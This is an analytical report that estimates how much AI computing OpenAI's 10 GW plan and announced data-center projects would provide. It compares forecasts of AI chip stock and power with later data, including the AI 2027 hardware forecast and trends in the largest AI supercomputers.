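At the rule of thumb of 1,400 facility watts per H100e, 10 GW would power 7.1 million H100e, or 36% of the 20 million that existed at the end of 2025. At the average for OpenAI's fleet at that date, about 1,090 watts per H100e, it would power 9.2 million, or 46%. These results aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's figure is probably in IT watts. At a PUE of 1.4, it would be about 1,530 facility watts. If the plan's 10 GW is facility power, it would therefore support only 6.6 million H100e on hardware like OpenAI's.

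By these numbers OpenAI's fleet, with all its Blackwells, needs more facility watts per H100e than H100s do, but only because the rule of thumb is too generous to the H100. The table counts the full server and network power and a peak PUE of 1.4 for all four kinds of hardware:

| Hardware | IT watts per H100e | Facility watts per H100e | 10 GW of facility power | 10 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
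| H100 | 1,454 | 2,036 | 4.9 million | 6.9 million |
| OpenAI's average, end of 2025 | 1,090 | 1,526 | 6.6 million | 9.2 million |
| Abilene in 2026 (Blackwell) | 809 | 1,132 | 8.8 million | 12.4 million |
| New Mexico, projected for end of 2028 | 343 | 480 | 20.8 million | 29.2 million |

The definition of the gigawatt changes the result by a factor of 1.4, and the choice of hardware changes it by a factor of 4.2. The table includes H100s only as a reference point, since nobody would fill a new data center with them now. Blackwell is a reasonable lower limit for the plan.

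The last row, which stands in for Rubin and whatever Nvidia sells after it, comes from Epoch AI's projection for the New Mexico site. Epoch AI expects the Stargate sites to use Blackwell chips at first and Rubin chips later. It calculates the computing capacity of unfinished sites from their power and the trend in efficiency, so the ratio is a forecast rather than a specification. The ratio is 2.4 times better than at Abilene.

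Forecasts like this can change within months. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected 4.2 million H100e for Shackelford County, and by July it had lowered the projection to 3.6 million for the same 1.4 GW of IT power. At Shackelford's newer ratio of H100e to power, 10 GW of facility power would support 18.5 million H100e instead of 20.8 million.

Epoch AI wrote in April that Stargate's seven sites would power the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the world's total AI compute at the end of 2025. Its figures for the individual sites add up to about 18 million, so "20 million" is generous rounding. The comparison is otherwise sound, but it compares chips that will mostly start running in 2028 with the stock from three years earlier, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI will have as much computing capacity as everyone else combined.

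Every share would be larger if measured against the chips in operation instead of all the chips sold. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. A 10 GW plan with Abilene's hardware equals 55% of that number if the 10 GW is facility power, compared with 44% of the 20 million sold.

The plan looks largest when compared with OpenAI's own fleet. If both figures are in IT power, 10 GW is a little over five times what the company had at the end of 2025. In H100 equivalents, the plan is seven times the fleet if it uses Abilene's hardware and 17 times if it uses the chips projected for 2028.

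### The stock when the plan is complete

At Abilene's efficiency, 10 GW of facility power would support 8.8 million H100e, equal to 44% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But the stock will keep growing while OpenAI builds. If growth continued at its recent pace, the stock had doubled to about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, and the same 8.8 million would have been 22% of it.

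For a later date, the calculation is:

Share = H100e in the finished plan ÷ (20 million × yearly growth ^ years after 2025)

The stock in this formula includes the plan's own chips, so the result is a true share of the total and can't exceed 100%.

The letter has no completion date, so the table uses two assumed dates, the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. Most of the Stargate sites should be finished by the end of 2028, but that date is optimistic for a plan that has lost much of its original financing. The end of 2030 allows for two years of delay, although PORTS-Pike would still be two years from completion. For 2030, the table also assumes that the plan's chips become 1.26 times as efficient each year after 2028, the rate Epoch AI uses for systems several years ahead. This raises the plan's capacity from 20.8 million to 33 million H100e, if the 10 GW is facility power.

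| Growth of the stock per year | Stock, end of 2028 | Plan's share | Stock, end of 2030 | Plan's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 68 million | 31% | 152 million | 22% |
| 2.0× | 160 million | 13% | 640 million | 5% |
| 2.5× | 313 million | 7% | 1,950 million | 2% |

If the 10 GW is IT power, all the shares are 1.4 times as large.

The highest rate is close to recent growth, and the other two allow for a slowdown. Growth of 1.5-fold a year from the end of 2025 now looks too low through 2028. With about 40 million H100e by September 2026, the stock would have to grow only 1.26-fold a year to reach 68 million by the end of 2028. The highest rate looks too high. Even if every chip in a stock of 313 million H100e were as efficient as those projected for New Mexico, the stock would need 150 GW of facility power, about six times what it needed at the end of 2025. The middle rate seems the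 safest of the three for 2028, and at that rate OpenAI's plan would be about an eighth of the world's capacity.

These shares are slightly too high if OpenAI fills the buildings gradually, because the earlier buildings would hold older chips. If half the power went to hardware like Abilene's, the finished plan would total 14.8 million H100e, and its 2028 share at twofold growth would fall from 13% to 9%.

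A delay reduces the plan's share whenever the stock grows faster than chips improve. Each year of delay multiplies the share by the annual improvement in chip efficiency divided by the annual growth of the stock. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the multiplier is 1.26 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.5. At 1.5-fold growth it is 0.84, so a year's delay would matter much less. This assumes that OpenAI waits to buy the chips until the buildings are ready. If it had already bought them, the efficiency gain would disappear and the share would fall faster.

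### The plan and a year's additions

Huang compared the plan with one year of Nvidia's shipments rather than with the existing stock. In numbers of GPUs, this is about right for 2025. He also said that the plan was twice what Nvidia had shipped the year before, but estimates from revenue put shipments in the year that ended in January 2025 at about four million chips, or three million without the H20. The plan's four or five million GPUs would be at most about 1.7 times that number.

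The average GPU in the plan would also have more computing power than the average GPU shipped in 2025, because the 2025 shipments still included Hoppers. If all of the plan's 4.5 million or so GPUs were Blackwells, they would amount to 11.4 million H100e. All designers sold a little over 10 million H100e in 2025, of which Nvidia probably accounted for around 7 million. In computing power, the plan is closer to a year and a half of Nvidia's shipments at the 2025 rate.

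A 10 GW plan with Abilene's hardware equals about 0.9 years of worldwide compute additions at the 2025 rate if the 10 GW is facility power, or 1.2 years if it is IT power. This comparison is more useful than one with the existing stock for judging how much the plan would strain the chip supply, but it assumes that chip factories don't expand.

By 2028 they should be making far more. If the stock grows by a constant factor each year, the final year's additions equal the year-end stock multiplied by (1 − 1 ÷ growth factor). That gives about 23 million H100e added in 2028 at 1.5-fold growth, 80 million at twofold growth and 188 million at 2.5-fold growth. The finished plan's 20.8 million H100e would equal about eleven months of that year's output at the slowest rate, three months at the middle rate and six weeks at the fastest.

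OpenAI wouldn't install all 10 GW in one year, though. If it spread the deployment evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2028, it would install 4 GW a year. The 4 GW installed in 2028 would be about 8.3 million H100e, or 10% of the world's additions that year at twofold growth.

### Which answer belongs to which question

The shares for completion dates and for additions in 2028 cover the three growth rates. The rows before those give percentages of the stock at the end of 2025.

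| Question | If 10 GW is facility power | If 10 GW is IT power |
|---|---|---|
| None: planned power divided by the TDP of existing chips | 100% | 100% |
| How much would the plan add to the power that AI hardware needed at the end of 2025? | 34–42% | 48% |
| How much computing would it add with 1,400 facility watts per H100e? | 36% | n/a |
| How much with hardware like OpenAI's 2025 average? | 33% | 46% |
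| How much with the Blackwells that OpenAI uses at Abilene? | 44% | 62% |
| How much with the chips projected for the end of 2028? | 104% | 146% |
| What share of the world's computing would it be if finished at the end of 2028? | 7–31% | 9–43% |
| What share if finished at the end of 2030? | 2–22% | 2–30% |
| How many years of the world's 2025 additions would it take, with Blackwells? | 0.9 | 1.2 |
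| How many years of 2028 additions, with the chips of that year? | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2–1.3 |

A utility or grid planner needs the comparison in power. Someone asking how much influence the plan would give OpenAI over the world's computing supply needs the plan's share of the stock on the completion date. A chip buyer worried about shortages needs the plan compared with yearly additions to the stock.

The 104% for late-2028 chips is close to the naive 100% only because two errors in the naive comparison happen to cancel. Confusing chip power with facility power and using a stock from a few months too early together make the plan look about three times too large. Ignoring that 2028 chips are more efficient than the average chip in the 2025 stock makes it look about three times too small.

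## Adding up announced projects

OpenAI's 10 GW is one plan among hundreds. Several organizations have added up such plans or forecast the capacity that will exist in a given year, and their totals run from 50 to 306 GW. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each total includes, but after adjusting for these, the totals still differ by up to a factor of two.

### What each total counts

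The smallest total comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its November count was 93 large "AI factories", its term for cutting-edge data centers designed for AI, with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, or about 540 MW each, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). The IEA tracks these data centers by satellite. If the count comes from that tracking, it covers only sites where work is visible, which would explain why the total is so low. Epoch AI lists 99 sites, with 20.4 GW of facility power in operation. If the two lists largely overlap and the IEA's figure is also facility power, about two fifths of the 50 GW is already running.

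The energy research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) forecasts that the United States will have 118 GW of data centers by 2030 and 194 GW by 2035 (*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*, 2026). The forecast is dated July 21. Seven months earlier, BNEF had predicted 106 GW for 2035. The forecast covers all types of data centers, and BNEF expects AI to use more than half of the capacity. It starts from a list of projects but includes only what BNEF considers likely to be built.

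The consultancy McKinsey starts from demand for computing instead, and its *Data center demands* puts worldwide AI demand at 156 GW in 2030, up from 44 GW in 2025, in a scenario called "continued momentum". Other workloads bring the 2030 total to 219 GW. The underlying article dates from April 2025, before most of that year's large announcements. McKinsey also gives 124 GW as the AI capacity added from 2025 to 2030, but this includes 13 GW added in 2025, which is already counted in the 44 GW.

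Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) has the largest total, 306 GW. It covers 377 publicly announced projects worldwide of more than 100 MW each. Developers proposed 36 GW from 2021 to 2023, 89 GW in 2024 and 181 GW in 2025. The average proposal was 500 MW from 2021 to 2024 and 1,430 MW in 2025. AI accounts for 58% of the power proposed in 2025.

| Total | Published | Region | Year it refers to | Data centers covered | Kind of power | Kind of total |
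|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, in Morales: 50 GW | November 2026 | Probably worldwide | When the sites are finished | 93 large AI sites | Unspecified in the headline figure | Project count |
| BloombergNEF: 194 GW | July 2026 | United States | 2035 | All | Undefined "installed capacity" | Forecast of the whole stock, based on projects |
| McKinsey: 156 GW | April 2025 | Worldwide | 2030 | AI only | Undefined "capacity demand" | Forecast of the whole stock, based on demand |
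| Uptime Institute: 306 GW | January 2026 | Worldwide | None | All above 100 MW | "Provisioned power", probably facility | Project count, with no discount |

BNEF's 194 GW for one country is larger than McKinsey's 156 GW for the world, but the two don't conflict, because BNEF's figure is for five years later and includes ordinary data centers. Uptime's 306 GW covers only new projects, while the two forecasts also include existing capacity. None of the four figures is a total of requests to utilities, which would probably be larger.

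Estimates of existing US data center capacity depend on definitions. BNEF counts 47 GW at the end of 2025. S&P Global counts 64.4 GW for the same year, including cryptocurrency mining, cooling and lighting. S&P Global's figure is 1.37 times BNEF's, close to the ratio of facility power to IT power, although mining may account for part of the difference. S&P Global's growth rate of 25% implies about 52 GW in 2024, whereas the fuel cell company Bloom Energy put operating US data centers at about 25 GW that year, according to Utility Dive.

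### AI capacity in 2030 on a common basis

One can convert three of these organizations' forecasts into rough figures for the world's AI data centers in 2030.

IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) projected that data centers' electricity use would grow from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows use tripling at AI data centers and growing by 40% at conventional ones. These figures imply that AI data centers would use about 170 TWh in 2025 and 510 TWh in 2030. The 2030 figure equals an average draw of 58 GW. Data centers usually draw 60 to 80% of their capacity, so this would require 73 to 97 GW of facility power capacity. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) puts the IEA's November projection for all data centers slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh.

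BNEF forecasts 118 GW of capacity in the United States by 2030. If AI takes at least half of that, US AI capacity would be at least 59 GW. In a separate scenario based on chip sales, BNEF assigns 207 of 325 GW of new AI capacity, or 64%, to the United States. If the country has the same share of all AI capacity, the worldwide total would be at least 93 GW.

McKinsey's 156 GW is well above both, mainly because it starts from 44 GW. The world's stock of AI chips needed about 24 to 29 GW of facility power at the end of 2025, and the IEA's 170 TWh implies a similar 24 to 32 GW. McKinsey may be using a broader definition of AI work. Applying its 3.5-fold growth to the 24 to 29 GW gives 85 to 103 GW, in line with the other two estimates. An estimate of 70 to 100 GW therefore has better support than 156 GW, at least for the chips that the sales data cover.

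### How a pipeline becomes inflated

A pipeline is the sum of all projects that developers have proposed but not finished. It can grow without anyone intending to build more.

Duplicate requests can inflate totals of planned capacity. Suppose a developer wants a single 500 MW data center and asks utilities in three states for a connection, planning to build wherever it can get power first. Each utility records 500 MW, so a national total of utility requests includes 1,500 MW for this one project. The developer will later drop two of the requests, but until then the utilities may not know that they are competing for the same customer. A list organized by named project avoids most of this double counting. It can still count a campus twice if the landowner and the future tenant announce it separately. OpenAI's 10 GW plans with Nvidia and for Stargate also overlap, so adding them together would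 count some capacity twice.

Many proposals are also speculative, because announcing a site costs far less than building it. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed schemes could need 50 GW, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, and as much as the IEA projects for the 93 large AI sites.

Developers often announce the full size of a campus when they have money or customers for at most the first phase. The largest entry on Uptime's list is an 11 GW campus in Amarillo, Texas, that Fermi America is planning with the Texas Tech University System. Energy Central reported that by April 2026 the plan had grown to 17 GW, but the site had no tenant and no buildings. That increase alone would add 6 GW to a total of announced projects, more than four times the facility power of Colossus 2 in September.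 The seven largest AI campuses proposed on Uptime's list total 45 GW, so a few decisions about phasing can change the overall total considerably.

Developers also scale back projects, as at Crusoe's Goodnight site. Uptime compares each project's progress with the initial proposal, so Uptime's total may not fall when this happens.

Counting grid connections or on-site power plants also inflates estimates. According to the IEA, data centers often start with a larger grid connection than they need and add servers over time. Sites that run on their own gas plants need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than their load. BNEF counts 124 GW of announced on-site gas plants for US data centers, which could supply only 73 to 95 GW of demand at those ratios. It could find a target date for just 56% of the 124 GW. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the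 United States.

Announced sizes are less reliable when developers are inexperienced. BloombergNEF found that companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, and that those 52 total 87 GW. The firm also divides each project's size by that of the largest project its developer has completed. For the 100 largest projects, the median ratio rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025.

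### Why totals can also be too low

A list of announced projects leaves out those not yet announced, which could make up a large share of the total for the 2030s. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that BNEF raised its forecast for 2035 from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW the following July. BNEF says the biggest reason for the latest increase was the announced US pipeline, which had grown by 101 GW since December. The forecast had therefore been tracking existing announcements without allowing for future ones.

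Actual construction has also outpaced short-range forecasts. BNEF's count of 47 GW at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than it had predicted, Utility Dive reports. In the main Texas grid operator's area, BNEF found 8.9 GW, 20% more than the 7.4 GW it had expected. S&P Global's figure of 64.4 GW was 11% above its June 2025 forecast. These errors are small compared with the gap between announcements and construction, but the forecasts were for the same year they were made, when much of the capacity was already under construction.

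Size thresholds leave out further capacity. Uptime's total excludes every project of 100 MW or less, and the IEA's covers only large AI sites.

BNEF's US scenario based on chip sales is 42 GW above its main forecast in 2030 and 63 GW above it in 2033. BNEF treats this scenario as an upper bound because it assumes no limits on power, and suggests that owners might close the gap by replacing old chips sooner or deploying more chips abroad. Utility Dive describes the scenario's 207 GW as US demand in 2033, but BNEF describes it as AI server capacity added from 2023 to 2033. Total US capacity would be higher, since it would also include older and non-AI data centers.

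Grid connections could limit what gets built. BNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. The forecast rise from 47 GW to 194 GW in ten years would add 147 GW. At 10 GW a year, the grid would supply 100 GW of that, leaving about 47 GW for on-site plants, close to BNEF's estimate that 48 GW of on-site gas will be needed. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how fast utilities can connect new sites.

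### How much gets built, and how fast

The best evidence on how many proposed projects get completed comes from Uptime Institute, which tracks the projects on its list. Of those proposed from 2021 to 2024, 12% were running by January 2026, and only in their early phases. Another 37% were in planning or development with nothing running, 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled, and developers had canceled 3%. The low share of cancellations is weak evidence that the rest will go ahead, because a developer can stall a project for years without canceling it.

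Uptime expects half of all projects above 100 MW to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, and it concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in use. That figure is right only if the completed projects together reach half of their planned power. If Uptime means that half of the completed sites will fall short, 25% is too low because it leaves out any power those sites use. If those sites reached half their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5%.

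For Uptime's whole list, 25% is 77 GW. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 670 TWh a year, while the IEA projected in April that all data centers would add 465 TWh to their annual electricity use by 2030. For the two figures to agree, some of the 77 GW would have to open after 2030 or run below capacity.

Figures for capacity under construction are firmer than those for proposed projects. MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) reports that more than 47 GW was under construction worldwide in December 2025, enough to expand global capacity by roughly 50%. That is about 15% of Uptime's 306 GW, even though MSCI's figure isn't limited to giant sites. In its June 2026 slides, the IEA counted 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States.

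Most of the delay comes before construction starts. BNEF puts the full development time at 5.3 years for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, and 8.4 years for everyone else. Preconstruction, which includes securing land, permits and power, takes 3 of those years for the four large companies and 5.7 for the others. That leaves 2.3 and 2.7 years for construction, a much smaller difference. A project that has broken ground should therefore get a much smaller discount than one still waiting for a permit, even if its builder is inexperienced.

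The leading AI sites have been faster than these averages. Epoch AI records when land clearing or construction first becomes visible at each site, when the site first shows signs of operation, and when its estimated facility power first reaches 1 GW. New Carlisle took about nine months to go from first operation to 1 GW, and Colossus 2 took about eight. Abilene went from 288 MW to about 1.15 GW between March and November 2026. Crusoe started construction there in June 2024, so the site took at most two and a half years to reach 1 GW.

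These times are approximate because satellite images and permits arrive irregularly. Epoch AI notes that a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when the evidence first shows it above 1 GW. The three campuses are also among the most successful, with wealthy customers waiting for them, so their speed is a poor basis for predicting when an average gigawatt proposal will open.

### A pipeline discounted by stage

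A discount by stage multiplies the planned power at each stage by the share that one expects to be running on a given date:

Expected capacity = sum over stages of (planned power × assumed share running)

The example uses Uptime's 306 GW and the end of 2030. Uptime gives the status of the 2021 to 2024 proposals as shares of projects, so the example assumes projects at each stage have the same average size. The percentages in the last three columns are illustrative assumptions, not measured completion rates.

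| Stage in January 2026 | Planned power | Low assumption | Central assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early phases live | 15 GW | 60%: 9 GW | 75%: 11 GW | 90%: 14 GW |
| In planning or development, nothing live | 46 GW | 30%: 14 GW | 45%: 21 GW | 65%: 30 GW |
| Uncertain, delayed or stalled | 60 GW | 5%: 3 GW | 10%: 6 GW | 25%: 15 GW |
| Canceled | 4 GW | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Announced in 2025, status unknown | 181 GW | 10%: 18 GW | 20%: 36 GW | 35%: 63 GW |
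| Total | 306 GW | 44 GW | 74 GW | 122 GW |

The central result is 24% of the planned power, close to Uptime's 25%. This agreement does not confirm the result, because other reasonable assumptions give values from 14% to 40%.

The estimate depends most on the share assumed for the 2025 proposals. Raising that share by ten percentage points adds 18 GW, compared with 6 GW for the stalled projects and 1.5 GW for those already partly live. The central case uses a low share, 20%, because of long development times. If preconstruction began when the projects were announced, BNEF's average development times would put completion in 2030 for the four large companies and in 2033 for the rest. Colocation companies, which lease space to others, account for about 80% of the power proposed in 2025, so most of it would arrive after 2030. If colocation companies build as fast as Crusoe did at Abilene, the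 high case is more realistic.

Comparing the result with the existing stock of AI hardware also requires removing the ordinary data centers. If the 58% AI share of the 2025 proposals holds for the whole list, 43 GW remains in the central case, or 1.5 to 1.8 times the facility power that the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. Without the discount, the AI projects would total 178 GW, or six to seven times what those chips needed. The 43 GW includes some early phases that were already running, so the new capacity is slightly smaller.

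Adding the 43 GW to the existing 24 to 29 GW gives 67 to 72 GW of AI capacity in 2030, near the bottom of the 70 to 100 GW that the forecasts support. A somewhat low total makes sense because Uptime's list leaves out smaller sites and all projects announced since January 2026.

Applying the same completion rates to BNEF's 194 GW or McKinsey's 156 GW would be a mistake. BNEF has already left out the projects it considers unlikely, so discounting its figure further would count the same risk twice. McKinsey's figure is an estimate of demand, so it contains no projects that could be canceled.

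## Forecasts of the future stock, checked against what was built

Two sets of projections from 2025, one for the world's stock of AI chips and one for the largest single system, can already be checked against later data. The stock has grown slightly faster and needs far more power than forecast, and the largest system is well ahead of its projected trend.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The scenario's hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which puts the stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and forecasts growth of about 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million by the end of 2027.

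The growth rate is the product of two factors, 1.35 for better chips and 1.65 for more of them. The 1.35 measures performance per area of silicon, so a bigger chip doesn't count as a better one. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to do six times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100 with 2.4 times the silicon. That is 2.5 times the performance per area in three years, or about 1.35 times a year, the same as Epoch AI's historical trend. The sixfold figure is slightly high, because the forecast has Rubin improving on Blackwell by a factor of 2.4, while the separate gains Dean lists multiply to 2.24.

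The 1.65 figure depends on two manufacturing steps: advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and production of the high-bandwidth memory itself. Dean assumed that both would double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. Silicon wafers weren't a constraint, since AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. Dean expected wafer supply to become a constraint after 2027 and slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

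Both factors describe a year's production, from which Dean calculates the stock:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon produced, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.40 |
| H100e produced | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at the end of the year | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
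| Power of the stock | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

In 2025, for example, 9 million × 1.22 is 11 million H100e. Production from 2023 to 2027 adds up to 103 million. Dean adds about 2 million from before 2023 and subtracts retired chips, assuming that chips last roughly four years, which leaves 100 million. AI progress in the scenario affects these numbers only in 2027, when Dean raises performance per area from 2.2 to 2.4 because AI helps companies design specialized chips. Without that increase, 2027 production would be 55 million.

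Dean defines an H100e by total processing performance (TPP) instead of 8-bit operations. Using this definition would raise Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 from 20 million to 22 million. Dean also leaves out chips with a TPP below 4,000, which is just under the A100's. This excludes the H20, whose TPP is about 2,400, but H20s made up only about 4% of the computing power Nvidia sold in 2024.

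### Definition or error at the starting point

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it ended the year at 20 million H100e, it started at about 6.7 million, compared with Dean's 8.5 million. The gap had narrowed by the end of March 2025. Epoch AI's sales table gives 12.6 million for mid-2025, and if the stock grew to that level at a constant percentage rate, it would have been 9.2 million at the end of March, 8% below Dean's 10 million.

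Nearly all of the gap comes from old chips. Dean's figure includes 2 million H100e from before 2023. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's sales only from 2022 on, and its table has about 0.3 million H100e for that year from all designers. The chips sold earlier, which it leaves out, would have to total about 1.7 million H100e to explain the difference.

Epoch AI's earlier study of Nvidia's installed chips suggests that there weren't. In that study, the stock grew 1.7-fold in 2023 and 2.7-fold in 2024, reaching 3.9 million H100e at the end of 2024, which implies 0.85 million at the end of 2022. If Nvidia had 60% of the market, as Dean assumes for 2023, the total for all designers was about 1.4 million. By this estimate, about 1.1 million of the 1.7 million comes from the difference in definition and 0.6 million from error. The error may be larger, because the earlier study includes Nvidia's V100, which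 is too weak to count under Dean's definition.

Dean's figure for 2024 production closely matches Epoch AI's, at about 5 million H100e. Dean's 2023 figure of 2 million looks too high, since Epoch AI's data imply about 1.3 million.

### The stock and its power since then

The forecast values for dates within 2026 assume steady growth during the year:

| Date | Dean's forecast | Estimate from sales | Estimate ÷ forecast |
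|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5M | 6.7M | 0.79 |
| End of 2025 | 18M | 20M | 1.11 |
| Mid-2026 | 27M | 32M | 1.19 |
| End of September 2026 | 33M | 40M | 1.22 |

The last estimate assumes that the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports for the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the stock reached Dean's figure for the end of 2026 a quarter early and would pass 100 million around September 2027.

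The forecast was too low because sales grew faster than Dean expected. Sales in 2025 came to about 13 million H100e, compared with the 11 million forecast, and the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per area improved 1.35-fold a year, as the forecast assumed, silicon area must have grown about 1.85-fold a year. That is closer to the doubling that Dean had discounted than to the 1.65-fold growth in the forecast.

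The forecasters' own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), similarly rates compute growth as "mostly on pace", but puts overall progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted speed. Dean also expected the leading AI company to use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025. OpenAI's average was about 900,000, assuming steady growth between its year-end figures.

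The possible exception is the size of the largest training run. Dean projected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026. The largest known run in Epoch AI's list took about 5 × 10²⁶, an eighth as many, to train SpaceXAI's Grok 4. Companies disclose little about training, so a larger run could have gone unnoticed. Even a correct forecast of the stock can't show how much of it one developer will use to train one model.

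Dean's power forecast of 15 GW for the end of 2025 was much too low, since the stock needed 24 to 29 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts the total at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Epoch AI multiplies the TDP of all chips by 2.5 to estimate data center power, which also gives 30 GW for the 12 GW of chips in the stock. The stock therefore exceeded Dean's forecast by 60 to 100% in power but by only 11% in H100e.

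Dean assumes too little power per chip, allowing 1,000 watts of data center power for an H100, whose TDP alone is 700 watts. The rule of thumb for facility power gives 1,400 watts, and the full server, network and cooling factors give about 2,000. Dean's assumed efficiency improvement of 1.26-fold a year is, if anything, cautious, but the starting efficiency is far too high.

### The trend in the largest systems

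*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers individual systems, not the world total. It defines an AI supercomputer as a set of AI chips on one campus that, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. To find them, the researchers searched the web in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract system names, and checked the candidates by hand. They found about 500 systems, but the growth rates come only from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten largest when they opened.

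| Leading systems, 2019 to early 2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, 16-bit | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |

The researchers used 16-bit operations because few developers trained models in 8 bits in the early 2020s. Counting 8-bit speeds would have made systems from those years look more powerful than they were in practice.

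The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and later data support this estimate. Its American systems had 850,000 H100e in March 2025, about 75% of the dataset's total, so the total was about 1.1 million. That is 12% of the 9.2 million H100e that the sales estimates imply for that month.

The dataset's coverage is also uneven, with 20 to 37% of all H100s made by the end of 2024 but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's systems. Low coverage matters less for a trend in the largest systems than for a total, because owners tend to publicize their biggest sites. But omitting a very large system can still distort the trend. Epoch AI now puts Google's Papillion campus in Nebraska at 80,000 H100e in August 2024, when the first Colossus had about 25,000. The dataset had only about 95,000 TPUs in total.

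For 85% of the systems, the paper estimates power as TDP × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE. For Colossus in March 2025, this gives 200,000 × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10, or 313 MW. The factor of 2.03 covers servers and networking and comes from Nvidia's H100 servers, but the paper applies it to every chip. Newer systems have less overhead, so a fixed factor would understate the improvement in power efficiency from Hopper to Blackwell. A GB200 needs about a third less power per H100e than an H100 by TDP alone, and 43% less with servers and networking included.

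### The largest sites of 2026

The paper projects its trends forward from Colossus, the leading system at the time. By June 2030, the leading system would have 2 million chips and perform 2 × 10²² operations per second, or about 20 million H100e. It would need 9 GW of power, and its hardware would cost $200 billion.

For June 2026 the paper gives 500,000 H100e, but this is only one year's growth for a period of 15 months. The full 15 months at 2.5-fold a year give about 630,000. The table compares that with Colossus 2 in late June 2026, using the paper's PUE of 1.10 for both:

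| | Trend for June 2026 | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 630,000 | 1,112,000 | 1.8 |
| Chips | 360,000 | 440,000 | 1.2 |
| Power | 710 MW | 1,040 MW | 1.5 |
| Watts per H100e | 1,130 | 940 | 0.8 |

Colossus 2 was therefore ahead of the trend mostly because it used more power, and partly because Blackwell chips were more efficient than the trend predicted. With Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, the estimate would have been 1,190 watts per H100e, and the chips would have seemed less efficient than the trend predicted, but only because of the different assumption about cooling.

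New Carlisle also exceeded the trend, but with less efficient chips than the trend implied. In March 2026 it had 686,000 H100e, compared with 500,000 on the trend. It needed about 1,000 MW at the same PUE, or 1,460 watts per H100e, compared with 600 MW and 1,200 watts on the trend. Its power use per H100e was hardly better than that of Colossus a year earlier.

The paper's cost forecast was somewhat low. It forecast $14 billion of hardware for 500,000 H100e, and its estimate of $10 billion per gigawatt for buildings would add $6 billion, for a total of $20 billion, or $40,000 per H100e. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100e, or about $50,000 each.

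Since August 2024, the record computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year, but that estimate is based on ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1, a range that includes the paper's 2.5. Part of the gap between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from which systems are counted. In the paper, companies' systems alone grew 2.7-fold a year, or 3.0-fold if each system is measured in its fastest number format.

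Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100e in late November, a level the 2.5-fold trend does not reach until May 2027. Epoch AI does not expect a much larger site before the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion is projected to have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, which would also be ahead of the trend's 2.7 million.

The projection for 2030 is harder to meet because of power, which the paper identifies as the main constraint. The PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, one of the largest with a committed customer, should have 0.8 GW of IT power in 2028 and 8 GW by 2032. If capacity grows evenly from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032, the campus will have about 3.5 GW in mid-2030, less than half of what the trend requires. Developers may instead spread large training runs over several sites, as the paper suggests.

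### Growth in power times growth in efficiency

Computing capacity equals power multiplied by operations per second per watt. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in capacity = growth in power × growth in efficiency

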